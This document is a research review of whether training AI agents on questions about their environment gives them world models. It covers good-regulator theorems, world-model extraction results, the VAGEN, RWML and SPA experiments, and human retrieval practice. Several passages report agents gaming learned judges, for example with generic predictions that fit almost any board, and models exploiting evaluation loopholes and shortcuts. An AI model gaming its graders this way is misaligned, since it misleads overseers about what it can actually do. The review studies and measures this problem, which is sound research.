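Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true environment is left. They see having several acceptable models before that point as an advantage, since a model with limited capacity can ignore details that don't affect the agent's decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly holds that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. If the purpose changes, however, the model may lack properties it now needs.

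A well-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with an internal model. The model was trained to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of moves, but not what the board or screen would look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) tested how well such a model could evaluate policies other than the ones MuZero had been following. It found that the model generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies, which limited how much MuZero could improve its play by planning. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by favouring moves that its current policy is already likely to choose, where the model is more accurate. MuZero therefore plays very well even though its model is reliable mainly on the questions it was trained to answer.

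### When memory has to hold a model

The claim that competence requires a model is much older than this work. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. The paper's title is much better known than its proof, which establishes much less than the title suggests.

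Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby proved that the best regulator, if it contains no needless randomness, always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They counted any such response rule as a "model", even copying the input to the output or doing the same thing in every state. Their proof also assumes that the regulator can see the whole state of the system, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

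Wentworth's repaired version adds a delay. The regulator receives some information, decides what to keep in memory, and only later receives further information that determines which "game" it has to play. The theorem needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
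- The set of possible games is rich. Whenever two early experiences justify different beliefs about the system, the best play differs in at least one game.

Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must correspond exactly to the beliefs that Bayes' rule would justify about the state of the system. The proof is that if two experiences justify different beliefs, some game requires different play after each, so the memory must distinguish them. If they justify the same beliefs, the best play is the same in every game, so storing the difference would waste memory.

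This is close to the situation of an agent that tours a house and is questioned later, where the question plays the role of the game. An agent that doesn't know which question is coming has to remember everything that any possible question could require. If it has practised a fixed set of questions, it can discard whatever those questions don't cover. The condition on storage also matters, because without it an agent could keep a complete recording of its tour and work out the answers when asked, like the language-model agents that could reread their transcripts during Task2Quiz.

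Even a set of questions that includes the core tests may fail to distinguish between different beliefs if a scorer only marks answers right or wrong. For example, one agent in the ring might give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both should answer yes to "red now?" and no to "red after one step?" and "red after two steps?", so they can use the same memory and do equally well.

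*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that this is a general problem. Even perfect yes-or-no bets on every possible test can fail to reveal what an agent should believe. Varying the odds solves this. For example, the agent can choose between a prize if it sees red after one step and a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. An agent that puts the chance of red at 0.1 should take the ticket, while one that puts it at 0.3 should bet on red. If the offer is repeated with tickets of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the share of offers in which the agent prefers to bet on red is an estimate of the probability. Yes-or-no bets work well enough for questions with certain answers, such as where the key is.

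In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) question whether a good regulator needs a model inside it, pointing out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. This theorem applies much more widely, but it concerns only how an observer may describe the agent, and a list of answers could satisfy it too.

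### Reading a world off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They also give a procedure for extracting that knowledge from the agent's choices. An earlier version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *General agents need world models*.

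The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the probabilities of their effects never change. The agent must accept goals as instructions and always make the same choice in the same situation. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

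To see how the procedure works, give each room in the ring a sign with its name and put a sticky door between B and C, which lets the agent through on 70% of its attempts. Call this unknown probability p. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. Make its first step clockwise, then try the door ten times in all, getting through at most k times.
2. Make its first step anticlockwise, then try the door ten times in all, getting through more than k times.

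The agent commits itself with its first step, so the researcher doesn't need to watch the rest. With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so a perfect agent steps anticlockwise. With k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it steps clockwise. The researcher raises k from 0 until the agent switches direction, which happens at 7, then divides by the ten attempts to get an estimate of 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, because a door with a probability of 0.72 would also have given 7. With more attempts, the researcher could distinguish the two doors.

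The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its chance of success is always at least 80% of the best possible, it still has to switch at 7, because the gaps on either side are too wide for it to make the wrong choice. At 50%, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The general guarantee for the estimate p̂ is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten attempts at the door has depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps, going to the door and then getting a particular result, and the opening step adds one more. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.16 of the truth after ten attempts and within 0.05 after a hundred. Repeating the procedure for every room, action and outcome recovers all the rules by which the environment changes.

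The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, an enormous number, but Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only about n of them for each transition. They suggest there may be small sets of simple tasks that an agent can't master without learning enough to do, in principle, any task in that environment. Such tasks could be useful for training. This is probably the best theoretical argument for training agents on questions about their world.

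Not every set of goals is enough to pin down a world. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve in a single step even though nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely each one is to work. If every action had the same effects, for example, any choice would be the best one whatever those effects were. An agent that is slightly imperfect or plans only a limited number of steps ahead also need not learn transitions that rarely happen.

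They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. At a goal depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. The claim that agents built in other ways must also have a model rests on the theorem.

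### What kind of model the theorem finds

The theorem holds however the agent was built and trained, so it applies even to an agent that contains only a list of the right first steps for all the goals in the procedure. The researcher can recover the transition probabilities from this agent's choices just as well as from those of an agent with a map. A complete enough list of answers therefore contains the same information as a world model. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

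The difference between the list and the map appears when the environment changes, as with the locked door in the house. The theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it does not cover such changes.

The theorem also assumes full observability, which excludes much of what the probe questions were about. An agent that always sees the full state has nothing to remember, so the theorem doesn't show whether an agent would keep track of a key it passed ten minutes earlier. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the full state and to agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, δ has to be below one half, because tossing a coin between the two ways of achieving each goal already gives at least half the best possible chance of success.

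Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first step the agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, without ever working out where it is. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect at such goals without knowing anything about the transitions. The six-room ring has a milder version of the same problem.

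Nayebi's results deal with memory more directly. Suppose two histories end with the same view but call for opposite, confident bets. For example, one history might leave the agent in B and the other in C, with the question being about red after one step. An agent with the same memory in both cases must lose at least one of these bets. An agent that does well on average across many such pairs must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories, but only where the questions test the difference.

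Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption of uniform competence. In *World Models in Pieces*, they prove that a suboptimal agent whose actions depend only on its current state and goal can't stay within any fixed margin of the best possible performance as goals become arbitrarily deep. Small losses can compound, so an agent that gives up 1% of its chance of success at each of 100 stages is left with 37% of the best possible chance. Their result doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it suggests that few real agents will satisfy the assumption for the deep goals that give accurate estimates.

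Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. This allows for an agent whose model is accurate for some transitions and poor for others. The guarantee is also tighter for agents that do well on those goals. In their example at depth 100, it limits the error to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier bound. In a test maze with 625 squares, the agent took a nearly optimal route to collect a key and open a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

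The researcher must already know the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify the agent's version. Certification therefore works for checking an agent in a simulator but is much less useful in a place that nobody has measured. Lu and colleagues also propose training agents on these goals, starting with the bottlenecks that many routes pass through.

### Perfect answers and high scores

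These theorems imply that an agent must have a world model if it does nearly perfectly across a rich enough set of questions. They don't imply that training an agent on a set of questions will give it one. Training normally produces a weaker result, a high score on a sample of questions, which an agent can achieve in several ways without meeting the theorems' conditions.

An agent can have a high average score and still be wrong about part of its world. The ring has six possible moves, two from each room. If only one question in a hundred concerns a particular move, an agent can get every question about that move wrong, answer the rest correctly, and score 99%. The guarantee from Richens and colleagues no longer applies to goals that depend on that move.

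Nayebi's theorems require only good average performance, but their guarantees weaken quickly as that average falls. If an agent is tested with bets at K different odds and falls short of the best possible success rate by an average of δ̄, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten different odds, a shortfall of 1% allows a typical error of 0.15. A shortfall of 5% allows 0.32, which is enough to confuse an event that happens half the time with one that happens four times in five. These are upper limits, and the real errors may be much smaller, but a score alone can't show that they are. The average also covers only the mixture of questions in the test, so it too leaves the sixth move untested.

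Researchers also have to estimate an agent's performance on the whole set from its score on a sample. If an agent correctly answers 300 fresh questions drawn at random from the set, a researcher can be about 95% confident that its error rate on the set is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't work for questions the agent has practised, since it may have learned only those 300 answers. They might contain very little of the world model that a complete list of answers would contain.

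Finally, the theorems apply to agents that are already competent, and don't cover how training makes them so. In the ring, an agent that is equally likely to be in any of the rooms can answer "no" to every question about red and be right two times in three. To do better on the questions about one and two steps, it has to keep track of where it is. The theorems show that it can't get a perfect score otherwise, but during training it could stall at two in three, or learn some other rule that works on most of the practised questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether it gets further in practice.

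## What agents gain from being trained on questions about their world

Training an agent on a set of questions usually improves its answers to those questions, as it did for most question types with Das and colleagues' unblocked agent. To find out whether the agent has gained anything else, researchers must measure something besides its answers, such as how many tasks it completes. They have done this in several experiments since 2025 with agents built from language models, which often complete more tasks after the training. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning the right answers.

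### Rewarding an agent for describing its world

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, on five tasks. The model takes in images as well as text. In Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into a hole. In the other three tasks it finds an object in simulated rooms, moves objects with a robot arm, and writes code that reproduces a picture.

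At each turn, the agent had to write what the scene looked like now and what it would look like after its next move, and then choose the move. This amounts to asking it two probe questions every turn, "where is everything?" and "where will everything be next?" The simulator supplies the true answers. A second language model, called the judge, compares them with what the agent wrote, and the agent earns

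r_reason = β_s × match(ŝ_t, s_t) + β_w × match(ŝ_t+1, s_t+1)

Here s_t is the true state at turn t and ŝ_t is the agent's description of it. The next state is s_t+1, and ŝ_t+1 is the agent's prediction of it. The match is 1 or 0 if the judge gives a verdict, or something in between if the judge extracts the facts and a program compares them. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so two right answers earn one point. The agent also earned half a point per turn for keeping to the format and 10 points for completing the task. Sokoban allowed at most three turns, so perfect descriptions and predictions earned at most 3 points, much less than the 10 for solving the puzzle.

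The table gives test results for the same model at four stages. The drawing column shows similarity scores, and the other columns, except the average, show success rates.

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Finding objects | Robot arm | Drawing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Trained, free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
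| Trained, required descriptions | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Descriptions rewarded, new credit assignment | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The scores measure task completion, so they don't depend on the judge's opinion of the descriptions. Most of the improvement came before the agent was rewarded for accurate descriptions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent could reason however it liked, raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.67. Requiring the two descriptions raised it to 0.76, and at that stage the agent was rewarded for writing them in the right format whether or not they were true. Rewarding accuracy in the last step added 0.06.

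Not every version of the required format helped. When the agent had to describe only the present, its average fell to 0.56, because it never succeeded with the robot arm. When it had to predict only the next state, it averaged 0.68. Much of the benefit of requiring both came from one robot-arm task involving a drawer, where success rose from 0 to 0.88.

The last step also changed how training assigned credit. The standard method added up the reward at the end of an episode and passed credit backwards one word at a time, so a good description in the first turn had little connection to the reward it helped earn. The new method first estimated how well each turn went, then spread that credit over the words in that turn.

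Wang and colleagues trained agents with each change alone to separate their effects. Rewarding correct descriptions consistently improved on the baseline. The new credit assignment produced significant gains on some tasks but could make training unstable. Training was most stable with both changes. These comparisons measure success during training, so they don't show how much each change contributed to the 0.06 gain on the test.

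The drawing task has no changing world to predict, so it received only the new credit assignment, and it gained just 0.01. Adding the new credit assignment to agents that reasoned freely raised test success from 0.39 to 0.62 on one task but left it at 0.43 on Sokoban. Sokoban accounts for 60% of the gain in the last step, so the reward for correct descriptions probably mattered there, at least when the agent could assign credit for it properly.

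The effect also varied with the model. On Sokoban, the last step raised a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model from 0.63 to 0.92, but a 2-billion-parameter model from another family only from 0.36 to 0.39. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The success rates on individual robot-arm tasks are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each task had eight test episodes. If so, the rise from 0.91 to 0.97 is two more successes out of 32.

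### Descriptions that suit almost any scene

Some agents learned to satisfy the judge without describing the scene in front of them. Late in training on FrozenLake, where a gift marks the goal, an agent wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" for very different boards. This prediction comes true whenever the next move reaches the goal, so it becomes a safer guess as the agent gets better at the task. The agent can write it without noticing where the holes are.

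Wang and colleagues saw more of this problem in agents trained with the new credit assignment, which made them better at finding whatever the judge would reward. Agents settled on short, standard phrases even without a reward for correct descriptions, so such phrases alone are not a sign of the problem. They are suspect when they stay the same while the right answer changes.

They developed two remedies. In the first, the judge turns the agent's text into a structured list of facts instead of giving an overall verdict. A program then compares the list with the truth using an F1 score, which is high only when most of the stated facts are true and the agent has stated most of the true facts. A sentence that mentions only the gift scores badly because it leaves out the holes.

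The second remedy keeps a running count of the agent's most frequent sentences and penalizes the agent for using one inaccurately. In Sokoban, an agent lost 0.1 points if it used one of these sentences and its F1 score was below 0.7. This penalty is small next to the reward for a right answer, so an agent could still gain by repeating a sentence that is right often enough.

Generic descriptions make the reward for descriptions a poor measure of what a trained agent knows about its surroundings. They do not inflate the 0.82, which measures performance on the tasks themselves.

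### Learning to predict before learning to succeed

VAGEN rewarded descriptions and task success at the same time. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) separates them in a method called RWML, which makes its results easier to interpret. In the first stage of RWML, an agent receives no reward for completing tasks. It predicts the text that the environment will return, given an action and what has happened so far.

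An embedding model scores the prediction. It converts a text into a list of numbers, E, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the prediction and the real text is

d = 1 − cos(E(ŝ_t+1), E(s_t+1))

and the agent earns 1 if d is below a set threshold and 0 otherwise. It can therefore use different words from the environment, as long as the meaning is close enough.

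Prediction training alone raised success from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service problems. A control agent received the same data and the same amount of training but was rewarded only for correct formatting. It reached 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, so neither extra training nor better formatting explains the gains.

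This is some of the best evidence that training on questions about a world can improve how an agent acts in it, because the agent had never been rewarded for completing a task. But the advantage shrank once agents also trained on the tasks. Agents that learned to predict before training on the tasks reached 87.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for agents that trained only on the tasks. On τ²-Bench, the figures were 43.7% and 38.0%.

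Some of what the agents learned was fairly basic, such as which commands an environment accepts. This is part of a world model, but a much smaller part than knowing where things are. On ALFWorld, the share of actions that were invalid or inefficient fell from 59.3% to 39.5%. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as those naming a tool that doesn't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

The scoring method made a large difference. With a language model as judge, success on ALFWorld was 14.5% when the judge gave yes-or-no marks and 3.6%, worse than with no training, when it could give partial marks. The judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited its weaknesses. When the agent was trained to reproduce the environment's exact words, its success rate was even lower, at 2.8%, and it also lost 10 points on a test of general knowledge.

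Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also teach prediction first, in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* In their method, SPA, a language model plays a game while describing the current board and predicting the next one. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards and fine-tune the model on the corrected record. The model then trains on the game itself, still writing descriptions and predictions but rewarded only for winning. SPA uses much the same two questions as VAGEN, but it trains the agent on the correct answers instead of grading the agent's own.

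The table gives success rates, in percent, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The games were in text, and for the last two rows the board also included the coordinates of important objects.

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.3 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Trained on the game | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| Same, with coordinates | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| SPA, then trained on the game | 59.8 | 70.9 | 59.6 |

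The paper's headline result is a rise on Sokoban from 25.6% to 59.8%. Adding coordinates accounts for 27 of those 34 points, and prediction training for only 7. But on FrozenLake, prediction training accounts for 43 of the 49 points gained. Chen and colleagues report single runs, so the exact split is uncertain, but SPA beat the version with coordinates alone for all four small models they trained and on all three games.

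Prediction training alone lowered the agent's success rate at Sokoban from 15.7% with coordinates to 8.3% immediately after fine-tuning. Success rose above the alternatives only when the agent went on to train on the game. Prediction training seems to have made the game easier to learn without immediately improving the agent's play. The agent's predictions also remained unreliable, matching the true next board 31.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 46.6% later in training, even though it went on to solve 60% of its puzzles.

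Chen and colleagues compared SPA with their own version of VAGEN's reward, which reached 44.5% on Sokoban, 37.7% on FrozenLake and 0% on Sudoku. They tentatively suggest that rewarding descriptions and success together makes the two goals interfere. Two researchers worked on both VAGEN and SPA, but the comparison used a text version of a method designed for images, so it may understate how well that method works.

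The benefits were narrow. An agent trained on Sokoban with SPA won 15.9% of FrozenLake games, slightly fewer than the untrained model. On a larger Sokoban board with two boxes, it won 0.9% of games. Learning to predict a small FrozenLake board helped an agent learn a larger one, so some of the knowledge carried over when the rules stayed the same. This is useful for an agent meant to handle new levels of one game, but it gives little reason to expect better world models in general.

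### Whether the answers have to be right

If an agent gains by learning facts about its world, training on false answers should help it much less than training on true ones. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests this directly by training some agents to predict what the environment actually returned and others to predict a mismatched observation.

On ALFWorld, with the same 7-billion-parameter base model that RWML used, the mismatched answers lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8% but first-attempt success by only 2.75%. Across three settings, prediction accuracy fell by 15.3% to 61.6%, while success differed by 0.51% to 2.75%. In these settings, most of the agents' ability didn't depend on learning to predict the results of their actions.

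The result weakens the case that RWML's gains come from learning the consequences of actions. RWML's control agent was rewarded only for formatting, so its reward didn't encourage it to learn how ALFWorld describes things. An agent trained on mismatched observations does learn this, and may learn the names of objects and the commands that go with them. The formatting control therefore can't show how much of RWML's gain came from such familiarity. However, the two methods train agents differently, so the audit doesn't show that RWML would work equally well with the wrong answers.

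SPA's controls, by contrast, showed no gain. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on its own uncorrected descriptions and predictions, it later reached 39.2% on Sokoban, compared with 52.7% for an agent without prediction training. When they excluded the boards from the fine-tuning loss, fine-tuning brought no improvement. When they gave an agent random coordinates while it trained on the game, its learning collapsed.

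One possible explanation is that the base model's earlier training prepared it better for ALFWorld than for Sokoban. ALFWorld is written in ordinary English about kitchens and cupboards, while a Sokoban board is a block of symbols that the base model predicts much less well. The model may need only a reminder of ALFWorld's style, but it has to learn what Sokoban's symbols do. This is a guess, because no experiment here compares the two environments directly.

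### Matching the text or the decision

How a developer scores a prediction affects what the agent or model learns. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, arranges rewards by how closely a prediction must match the wording of the real outcome. The strictest rewards count matching words. They are hard to cheat, but they treat correct paraphrases as errors. Rewards for similar meaning, such as RWML's, accept paraphrases.

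A prediction can be similar in meaning to the truth and still mislead an agent. Suppose an agent in the four-room house predicts that it will see "a desk, a lamp, a chair and a book" in the study, which actually contains "a desk, a lamp, a chair and a key". The two descriptions are nearly the same in wording and fairly close in meaning, but an agent looking for the key would turn back after reading the prediction. The prediction "there's a key in here" shares far fewer words with the true description but leads to the right action.

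*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes rewarding predictions for leading to the same decision. Ideally, an agent π with history h should be equally likely to take each action whether it sees the predicted state or the real one:

π(· | h, ŝ) = π(· | h, s)

Developers often can't see all of an agent's action probabilities, so the method uses one action, a, from a recorded run. It asks a fixed reference agent how likely that action is in each case, and gives the prediction a reward of

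−| log π(a | h, ŝ) − log π(a | h, s) |

The highest possible reward is zero, which is given when the action is equally likely either way. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, training with this reward made predictions much more consistent with the real environment over whole tasks, without making individual predictions less exact.

These rewards mostly train a separate world model that an agent can consult. Using one of them to train the agent's own world model might make the agent act better but do worse on probe questions. If the reference agent never looks at the lamp, the reward doesn't train the model to get the lamp right. Grimm and colleagues found the same gap in models trained only on questions about value.

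*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to connect predictions with success. The agent proposes four actions, and a separate world model predicts the result of each. A critic, a network trained to estimate the agent's chance of eventually succeeding, then scores each result. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the highest-scoring action, and gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have agreed with real outcomes. After training, the agent acts without the world model.

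On ALFWorld, this agent succeeded at 87.5% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar amount of real interaction. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of school science tasks, the figures were 52.9% and 39.3%. The experiment also included PaW, which trains the agent itself to predict the next observation but not what that observation means for success. PaW reached 85.4% on ALFWorld but 35.6% on ScienceWorld, slightly below the agent with no prediction training. Each PaW figure comes from one run, so the small deficit may be chance, but the large gain on ALFWorld clearly didn't carry over to ScienceWorld.

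Gao and colleagues suggest this is because a loss that counts every word equally gives more weight to longer observations, whether or not they matter to the task. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces a brief confirmation that can decide whether the task succeeds. Much of the cabinet's list is also impossible to know in advance. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, a world model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Training an agent on questions about an unopened cabinet teaches it what cabinets usually contain, which helps it search but doesn't tell it what is in this one.

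### Which facts are worth asking about

According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), questions help most when the answer matters for the task and the agent can't get it from what it currently sees, so it has to remember something or work out something hidden.

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) tested the first condition in simulated robots that plan with a learned world model. The researchers added a loss for predicting quantities such as the position of an object or of the robot's hand. In each of four manipulation tasks, training on some quantity in the definition of success significantly raised the success rate. Training on quantities outside the definition didn't change the success rate. Adding relevant quantities didn't always help. In a coffee task, training on the object alone raised the success rate, but training on both the object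 and the hand did not. Some gains were modest, such as 4.2 percentage points for stacking in one system, and each model was trained only once.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) used environments with a hidden state that the agent had to infer. Training the agent to name the true state barely helped in simple environments, because the agent had already learned to track it through ordinary reinforcement learning. It helped more in complex environments and with a weaker learning method, where reward alone was failing.

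The researchers also tried a question that needs no answer key. They gave the agent an extra stream of symbols that partly revealed the hidden state, and trained it to predict each symbol before it appeared. In one difficult environment, this raised the agent's reward only slightly in familiar conditions, from 0.90 to 0.93. In unfamiliar conditions, the reward rose from 0.61 to 0.80, although those results varied considerably between runs.

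A developer can also choose the questions based on the agent's behaviour. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses a language agent's next action to identify which parts of an observation were relevant to that decision, and trains the agent to predict only those parts. Like a same-decision reward, this concentrates training on useful facts but leaves others out.

### Questions mixed into reading

Language models get much of their knowledge of the world from text, before they act in it. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) studied whether training on questions changes how a model stores information from text. The researchers invented biographies for 100,000 people, with facts such as each person's birth date, university and employer, and trained models from scratch. The training data included every biography but questions about only half of the people. The researchers then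 tested the models on the other half.

A model answered about 87% of the test questions correctly when questions were mixed in with the biographies from the start of training. A model trained first on one version of each biography, and only afterwards on questions, answered about 10% correctly, even though it had memorised the biographies. So early practice on questions about some people made facts about other people easier to retrieve. The questions about both groups of people used the same templates, but memorising the practised answers could not have produced this result.

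Varying the biographies also produced this benefit. When Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote each one in several ways and shuffled its sentences, a model that read these versions before practising any questions scored about 97%. They examined the models' internal activations and found that varied wording led a model to attach each fact to the person's name. With a single wording, a fact might be available only after the words that preceded it in the biography. The mixed-in questions may have worked in a similar way, since answering one requires the model to go directly from a name to a fact.

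These were small models reading artificial text, but Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a related effect with real documents in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They trained Llama 2 models on questions before, rather than after, training them on new documents. Accuracy on questions about the new documents rose from 30.3% to 48.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 46.4% to 62.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

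*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li's next paper, found that even when a model could reliably state a person's birth date, it was poor at judging whether the person was born in an even-numbered month unless it wrote out the date first. It also almost always failed to name a person from the facts in their biography. Practice had let the model use the facts to answer one kind of question, but not in every way a map would allow.

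### Retrieval practice in people

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for much longer. Retrieval practice means learning something by recalling it, usually in a test. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered, without feedback.

Five minutes later, students who had reread the passage remembered 81% of it, and those who had been tested on it remembered 75%. After two days the tested students remembered more, 68% against 54%, and after a week they still did, 56% against 42%. In a second experiment, students who read a passage once and recalled it three times remembered 61% of it a week later, while those who read it four times remembered 40%. The final test used the same task as the practice tests, so these results show that testing improved memory for the passage,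 but not that it helped students do anything new with it.

In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) combined 192 results from 122 experiments with 10,382 participants, in which the final test differed in some way from the practice. The average benefit of practising recall over restudying was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised recall scored above about 66% of those who restudied.

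The benefit of practice tests depended on how the final test differed from them. It was greatest when only the format changed, such as from short answers to multiple choice, and when people had to apply what they had learned or draw inferences from it. It was weakest for material that people had studied but not been tested on, and when the final test rearranged cue and answer, for example by giving the definition and asking for the term after practice in the other direction. People also benefited more when the final test called for the same answers as the practice tests, when practice involved explanation or fuller recall, and when they had done well in practice.

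The difficulty with rearranged questions resembles the language models' failure to name a person when given a fact about them. The results differ on untested material, because mixed-in questions greatly helped the models with people they had never practised on. Pan and Rickard's figures also measure learning, and don't show how much practising for a particular exam can inflate a school's scores.

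People and agents may benefit from questions for different reasons. Roediger and Karpicke's students gained from recalling a passage even though nobody corrected them. SPA's agent did worse when it trained on its own uncorrected descriptions than when it skipped that step. A developer who wants an agent to learn from questions therefore needs a reliable source of answers, which a simulator provides and most real environments don't.

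## How an agent can learn the answers without learning the world

Even a perfect answer key doesn't determine what an agent learns from it. Training strengthens whatever produced the right answer, and in most question sets a shortcut can produce it as well as a world model can. An agent can learn a shortcut without intending to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the view that when a model uses a loophole in an evaluation to reach a solution the evaluator didn't intend, it spoils the measurement, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

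Suppose the key is in the study in 70% of the houses where an agent practises. An agent that always answers "the study" is right 70% of the time without looking at anything, and only the other 30% of questions could teach it more. Some kinds of reinforcement learning make it hard to learn even from those. One common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and strengthens or weakens each one according to how its reward compares with the average. In its simplest form, the adjustment for answer i out of m is proportional to

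A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

If the agent answers "the study" every time, all its rewards for that question are equal and every A_i is zero. It then learns nothing, whether the answer is right or wrong for that house. It can improve only if it sometimes names another room, and it will keep improving only if its choice of room comes to depend on what it saw.

### Regularities in the questions

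*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Test-set Stress-Test, a way to measure how much better a model could get at answering blind by training on the questions. The question-only baselines described earlier don't measure this.

The researchers use cross-validation, splitting a visual benchmark's questions at random into five parts. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the parts, giving it the questions, answer options and right answers but no images, and then test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part in turn, starting from a fresh copy of the model, so every question is scored using a copy that was not trained on it. Because the model takes only text as input, it can improve only by finding patterns in the questions and answers.

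On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. On questions with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close the model's number is to the right one. The table shows the average score out of 100 before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 |
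| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

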